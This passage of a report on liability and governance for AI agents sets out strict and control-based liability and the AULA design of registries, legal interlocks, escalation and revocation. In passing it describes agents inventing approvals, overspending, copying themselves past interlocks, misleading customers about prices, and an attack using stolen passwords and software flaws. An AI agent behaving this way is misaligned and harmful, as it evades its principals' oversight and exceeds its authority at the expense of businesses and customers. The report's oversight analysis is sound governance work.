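Other proposals would make deployers strictly liable. The European Parliament recommended this in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. The injured person would not need to understand the system or show that anyone was careless. US brokers are in a similar position under the market access rule, since regulators can hold them responsible for every order that carries their identification. US states have also sought to hold developers strictly liable. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes such a claim alongside negligence and public nuisance claims, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

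However, a deployer may be unable to prevent the harm. A florist with five employees cannot inspect the model behind her ordering agent. If the provider updates the model overnight and the agent emails every customer's address to a stranger, she would pay for a mistake she could not have foreseen or prevented. Insurance would spread the cost, but the provider would have little reason to test its updates more carefully unless her insurer could recover the money from it. Strict liability would also leave deployers with an incentive to keep poor records. The injured person still has to show whose agent caused the harm, so a careless deployer would benefit if its agents could not be traced to it.

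Liability could instead follow control, as Jarmak proposes for responsibility inside organisations. The florist would pay for harm caused by her instructions, and the provider for harm caused by the update. The 2019 expert group similarly wanted strict liability to fall on whoever had more control over the risks of operating the technology. This divides the cost most fairly, and it puts pressure on the people who can prevent the next accident.

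Holding whoever controlled the agent liable is the slowest way to compensate a victim, who might wait years while several companies argue over which of them had control. A simple version of the rule would also penalize careful providers, because a provider that monitors its customers' agents and can stop them has more control than one that sells an agent and never checks on it. A court can avoid this by asking what control the provider could reasonably have kept.

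One way to combine these rules is to let Marta collect the full amount from the provider and have the companies divide the cost afterwards according to what each of them controlled. The delay then falls on the companies, which can wait longer than she can. The provider also has a reason to keep good logs, because without them it cannot make the weather service pay its share. Extending this arrangement beyond consumer products would help people like Leila and companies like Hugging Face. However, the provider may have to bear the whole loss if its suppliers are bankrupt or out of reach. Marta had the provider's name on her receipt, but somebody who loses money to an unidentified agent on an open network has no one to sue under any of these rules.

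## The Autonomy Under Law Architecture: one system for registration, rules and records

Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that organisations make agents easier to trace by admitting only registered ones to activities that may have legal consequences. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry would tie each agent to a legal person, either a human or an organisation such as a company. Before an agent's action took effect, software would check it against legal documents, and each company in a deal would keep a record of the result. This would connect identities, permissions, logs, owners and contracts, which companies often keep in separate systems. Most of AULA is still a design.

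### The legal attribution gap

A valid token can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap. To close it, they want the law to be able to answer six questions about every act:

- Which legal person did the agent act for?
- Did that person have the authority to do this, and did it pass validly to the agent?
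- Did that person have the legal capacity to act? (A child, for example, cannot enter into some contracts.)
- What rights and obligations did the act create?
- How can anyone enforce them?
- Who is liable for any loss, and for how much?

The questions apply to gains as well as losses, since an agent's work may produce valuable data that more than one company claims.

Better security does not answer them. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, for instance, confines an agent to a sandbox and controls which services it can reach. But the agent can still exceed its spending limit by ordering from a supplier whose website is on the approved list. The purchasing agent that bought $16,000 of servers could have done so from inside a perfectly secure sandbox.

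Some companies already treat the gap as a business risk. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have started blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because there is no agreement on how to verify an agent or who is liable for its mistakes. In documents for its planned share offering, Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the user or company that deployed it.

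The gap is easy to overstate. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had little trouble assigning responsibility because everyone knew whose chatbot had given the wrong answer. AULA would help most when several companies' agents deal with one another and someone later disputes who authorised what.

### Registration and legal instruments

Blycha and colleagues use two example agents to explain the design. Bob manages payments for a company, Globex, and Alice makes payments for Globex's bank, ACME.

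Each company registers its agent. The public entry contains no names, but it shows that an identified legal person stands behind it and whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority. The registrar knows who that person is, and the two companies identify themselves to each other in their contract. Registration also ties the entry to a particular AI system in a particular state, so a different system cannot act as Bob. Since providers often update their models, Bob's credential states whether its model is fixed, versioned or only vouched for by the provider.

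The companies then write the rules in what Blycha and colleagues call smart legal instruments, which are contracts and policies that combine ordinary legal language with code. Globex gives Bob a mandate, which works much like an employment contract, although Bob is not a party to it. A relationship contract between Globex and ACME sets out what their agents may ask of each other and how the companies will share any losses. Both companies load the same version of the contract's coded clauses.

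The code does not have to express the same idea as the legal text beside it. In one example, a contract requires an agent to act "as a good agent", and the code beside this clause makes it call for instructions five times a day before buying cinema tickets. While the agent is working, the code determines what it can do. If the parties later go to court, the legal text prevails unless they have agreed otherwise.

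The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing law could support contracts written partly in code, though it left open some questions about how they are formed and interpreted.

### The check before each action

Each agent has software called a legal interlock, which checks the agent's actions before they take effect. The interlock gets its rules from a control plane, the system that holds the agent's full legal record and sends out updates. The check has four possible verdicts.

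Suppose the relationship contract allows payments only to an agreed list of suppliers, and Globex's mandate limits Bob to $50,000 per payment. Bob might make these requests:

| Bob's request | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to a listed supplier | Allow | The payment goes ahead |
| $30,000 to an unlisted account | Deny | The payment stops |
| $30,000 to a listed supplier, on an invoice that contradicts the order | Escalate | Globex's treasurer decides |
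| $30,000 when the interlock does not know how much credit Globex has left | Forward | The control plane looks up the figure and decides |

For the allowed payment, Bob's interlock first confirms that Bob is still the system that Globex registered, then checks the payment against Globex's mandate and the relationship contract. Bob sends Alice the instruction with a signed credential, and ACME's software checks the credential against the registry's record. Alice's interlock then checks the payment against the bank's own limits, the credit agreement and the relationship contract, after which Alice pays the supplier.

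Suppose a forged invoice leads Bob to request a payment to an account that is not on the list, so Bob's interlock refuses it. If Globex had failed to load the list, or someone had tampered with Bob's interlock, Alice's interlock would still refuse the payment under the same clause. This second check is one of the strongest features of the design because it means ACME does not have to trust Globex's software.

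After each check, the interlock sends its company's control plane a record of the agent, the clause and its version, the verdict, the time and a hash of the instruction. The payment details normally stay with the companies. Software compares the two interlocks' signed records and logs any mismatch against both companies. For most actions this comparison happens afterwards, so it can't prevent the payment.

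The companies can require joint approval for their riskiest actions. Each interlock then supplies part of a credential only if its own verdict is "allow", and the action can go ahead only when there are enough parts. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tiger from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander could not normally mobilise fifty or more soldiers until his half of the tiger was matched with the ruler's.

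The paper is inconsistent about what should happen if Bob tries to pay $60,000, which is over Bob's limit. In the Alice and Bob example, the interlock refuses such a payment. Elsewhere in the paper, an action outside an agent's mandate is supposed to go to a person rather than be refused automatically, and in an example of a cross-border payment the interlock queries the control plane. A company could reasonably choose any of these responses, but its mandate would have to specify which one. The same question arises in the server purchase. Once the manager had corrected the limit to $10,000, AULA would have sent the new figure to the purchasing agent's interlock, which would have either blocked the $16,000 order or sent it to her.

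### Escalation and revocation

The interlock, not the agent, sends a case to a person, so the agent can't hide the request or invent an approval, as it could with a confirmation box in its own chat window. The treasurer sees a fixed description of the payment and the chain of authority behind it. If she approves, the interlock allows exactly that payment and records her name.

Blycha and colleagues expect software to learn from these decisions, so that it could refuse or escalate payments the treasurer would probably reject. It could not approve anything that the instruments forbid, and would have to ask her to change the rules if she kept approving the same kind of payment. Its mistakes would therefore delay a payment more often than allow an unauthorised one. Delay can also be harmful, for instance by making Globex break a contract, so the companies limit how much the software may restrict.

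Under ordinary agency law, if Globex has led ACME to believe that Bob may make payments, and then withdraws Bob's authority without telling ACME, Globex may still be bound by Bob's next payment. Under AULA, Globex's control plane immediately sends the revocation to Bob's interlock, and it then reaches ACME's interlock. The relationship contract can state that this counts as legal notice. If the message fails to arrive, ACME may go on accepting Bob's credential until it expires. For companies without a contract with Globex, a law would have to determine whether an entry in the registry counts as notice.

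### How authority passes to other agents

Suppose Bob creates three helpers to deal with a backlog of invoices. The mandate must permit this, and Globex can limit how many helpers Bob creates and whether they may create others. Each helper needs its own registry entry, linked to Bob's, and its own interlock before it acts. Its credential cannot give it more authority than Bob has. If Globex revokes Bob's authority, the helpers' credentials stop working too.

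A limit on each payment does not cap the total, so Blycha and colleagues add a master mandate, which can limit how much a group of agents spends and how many requests the group sends to people. An agent may not approve requests from helpers it created.

These rules apply only to agents that stay within the system. If Bob copies itself to a computer that has no interlock, the copy can act without a check. Companies that use AULA would refuse to deal with the copy, but others might not. The AULA paper acknowledges that nothing in the architecture prevents someone from copying an open-weight model onto outside hardware.

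The Hugging Face attack would have been a hard test for AULA. Its coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments that no principal had authorised, and AULA would have required a credential for each transfer of authority. But the agents used stolen passwords and software flaws to get in. AULA would have kept them out only if Hugging Face's servers had required proof of registration even from visitors with valid passwords, and if the agents couldn't have used the flaws to bypass that check. The AULA paper lists a formal analysis of how attackers might defeat the system as an open question.

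### Where the design could fail

Blycha and colleagues list eight limits: drafting, consistency checks that come after the act, liability that remains under common law, participants outside the framework, dependence on the framework, the human interface, legal personhood and defence use.

#### Drafting mistakes

The interlock enforces whatever the company wrote. The manager in the server purchase typed $20,000 instead of $10,000, and AULA would have enforced the wrong limit until she corrected it. Rules can also be correct but incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a profitable online business by misleading customers about prices. It could obey every rule, staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved companies, because nobody wrote a rule about honest pricing.

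Changes in the law create more drafting work. An instrument can refer to legislation, and its control plane can fetch the current text if the government provides a suitable interface. Australia provides one for federal law, but Singapore has not published one. Most legislation is not available as code, so someone still has to decide what an amended law requires of the agent.

#### Standards that resist coding

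"Reasonable" and "in good faith" have no exact meaning that can be written as code. AULA does not need one, because the contract can keep the legal standard and use code only for related matters such as a price limit. The companies can name a person, an AI model or both as an evaluator to assess whether the standard is met. By default, the evaluator's opinion informs the interlock's decision but does not determine it. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest a similar division within one company, with fixed rules for clear cases and a model for ambiguous ones. They illustrate it with an email agent but have not tested it.

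This is a good answer to the objection that law cannot be turned into code. But it leaves the companies dependent on the evaluator, and models judge some questions poorly. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which models recognised their own answers and scored them higher than other models' answers. An agent and an evaluator that run on the same model could miss the same errors.

That would weaken the case for adding more safeguards. Extra checks catch more unlawful acts only if they do not all miss the same ones. The proposal therefore calls for checks that use different methods, models and organisations.

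#### Delay

A computer should be able to compare a payment with a limit very quickly. Waiting for the control plane takes longer, an AI evaluator needs time to read the request, and a person may be asleep when it arrives. The delay these checks add in practice has yet to be measured.

Escalation can also recreate the problem of overloaded reviewers. When requests exceed the limit in the mandate, AULA can reduce what the agents may do or require a second approver. Reducing the agents' powers is safer than letting tired reviewers approve everything, but it slows the work.

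An interlock can keep working without its control plane until its stored copy of the rules expires. The agent may then lose some or all of its authority. A long failure of a widely used control plane could therefore stop many companies' agents at once.

#### Companies that do not join

The benefits depend heavily on how many companies take part. If 30 per cent use AULA and companies deal with one another at random, both sides will use it in only 9 per cent of deals (0.3 × 0.3). At 90 per cent participation, the figure rises to 81 per cent. A bank can protect itself before most companies join by refusing unregistered agents, but it may lose customers to banks that accept them. Blycha and colleagues want governments to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, which would solve this problem by giving the registry much more power.

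#### Control of the registry

An operator that can suspend an agent's registration can interrupt the business of the agent's owner. The registrar would also refuse to register new agents for a person whose earlier agents had lost their authority. A mistaken revocation could therefore shut a small company out of much of the economy, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

Blycha and colleagues want each country to have its own public or commercially independent registry. Control-plane operators would owe a court or regulator a duty to protect the records and keep them confidential, and would have to be impartial when deciding matters for other companies. These safeguards are sensible, but the authors say the rules for operators are not settled. Anyone could check the registry's signatures and detect a changed entry, but outside tests cannot show that a registry publishes every record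 it holds.

#### Responsibility without a known cause

AULA is much better at principal attribution than causal attribution. If many registered shopping agents together pushed up an energy supplier's price, the records would identify every principal but would not trace the increase to a single cause. The relationship contract can help by setting the companies' shares of a loss in advance, but the supplier's other customers have not signed it and would have to rely on ordinary law.

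### What exists and who benefits

A version of AULA is running in supercomputer simulations that compare the harm agents do under different parts of the design and under existing controls. The results are planned for a later paper. The detailed technical specification of AURA, the protocol agents would use to prove their authority to other companies, is also left for future work.

Blycha and colleagues assess AULA against the failures in the Australian government study by Reid and colleagues. They describe some failures, such as a broken trail of records between companies, as "prevented by construction" when both companies use the system. For others, including agents that copy themselves, they claim only that AULA limits the damage. These are judgements about the design, not test results.

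The closest cited measurements come from Flinders University in Australia, where Kereopa-Yorke and Praino built a layer of fixed rules around models that answer questions for the public sector. The layer checked sources and citations and sent risky questions to a person. Over about 12,600 scored answers, it improved all four models tested. An earlier version narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates of ten models from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. These results are good evidence that rules outside a model can make different models behave more alike. They provide little evidence about payments or contracts, because the researchers tested single answers and excluded agents from their recommendations.

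The authors have an interest in AULA's adoption, as they invite governments and companies to contact them for confidential commercial discussions about implementing it. They also cite a patent application by the company LexChip for enforcing legal clauses in a device's hardware. Open protocols would let other suppliers compete, though whoever maintained the protocols would control their specification and certification. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI companies should not own the legal infrastructure that governs them, because this creates a conflict of interest. The same argument is a reason not to let sellers of AULA systems write the registry's rules.

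### Two lighter proposals

Companies could adopt parts of this much sooner. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the people who decide to build, release or keep running an AI system. The researchers want organisations to state publicly who inside can stop a system, who outside can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. An organisation that has never used or tested a stop should say so.

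Before acting on an important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether people could still stop or undo it. It would add the outcome later. These records would cover standing instructions to agents and earlier choices, such as classing an incident as minor. When OpenAI let its June test run continue, for example, such a record would have shown who made the final decision and preserved any objection.

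A supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary that protected the names of people who had objected. After a serious failure, a review would judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available, not just whether it turned out badly. This should discourage companies from blaming the nearest employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

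One company could start publishing this information without waiting for its competitors, and without a registry, new contracts or changes to its agents. But the company would be reporting on itself, and publication alone would not give outsiders the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave that power to later contracts and laws. Their record would also miss a harmful payment that an agent made in seconds under a sensible instruction.

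Shi and DiFranzo offer a way to examine such a payment. Their action-path test follows one action through seven stages, from permission to the chance to challenge the result. Applied to the server purchase, it shows both what was missing and what AULA would add:

| Stage | In the server purchase | With AULA |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent used an outdated limit | The interlock uses the current mandate |
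| Action | The agent ordered $16,000 of servers | The interlock checks the order before it takes effect |
| Trace | Three logs had gaps between them | The companies keep signed records that they can compare |
| Checkpoint | Nobody had to approve the order | The mandate can send it to a person |
| Validation | Nobody checked it independently | The other company's interlock also checks it |
| Recovery | The buyer needed the supplier's help | Revocation prevents later orders, but does not reverse this one |
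| Challenge | The buyer could use a dispute process or go to court | The contract sets a process for the companies, and others can go to court |

AULA adds most to the first five stages. It does much less to undo a completed action or to help someone outside the contract, such as a job applicant whom an agent rejected.

Public descriptions of other agent systems have a similar imbalance. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Forty clearly described how the agent's tools worked, and 37 described how the system recorded its actions. Only six made clear where someone could intervene, four described an independent check, two explained how to recover from a mistake and one explained how to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed technical sources, so the sample is not representative. Companies may also have controls that they do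 not describe in public.

A company can easily try the test on a single refund or deleted file, and it can reveal a missing link that would not show up in a list of security features. The company might find that it can restore deleted code but cannot recall an email that the same agent sent. The test does not fix the problem or show how often it occurs. For an action that involves several companies, the tester would also need access to records from all of them, which AULA's contracts are meant to secure.
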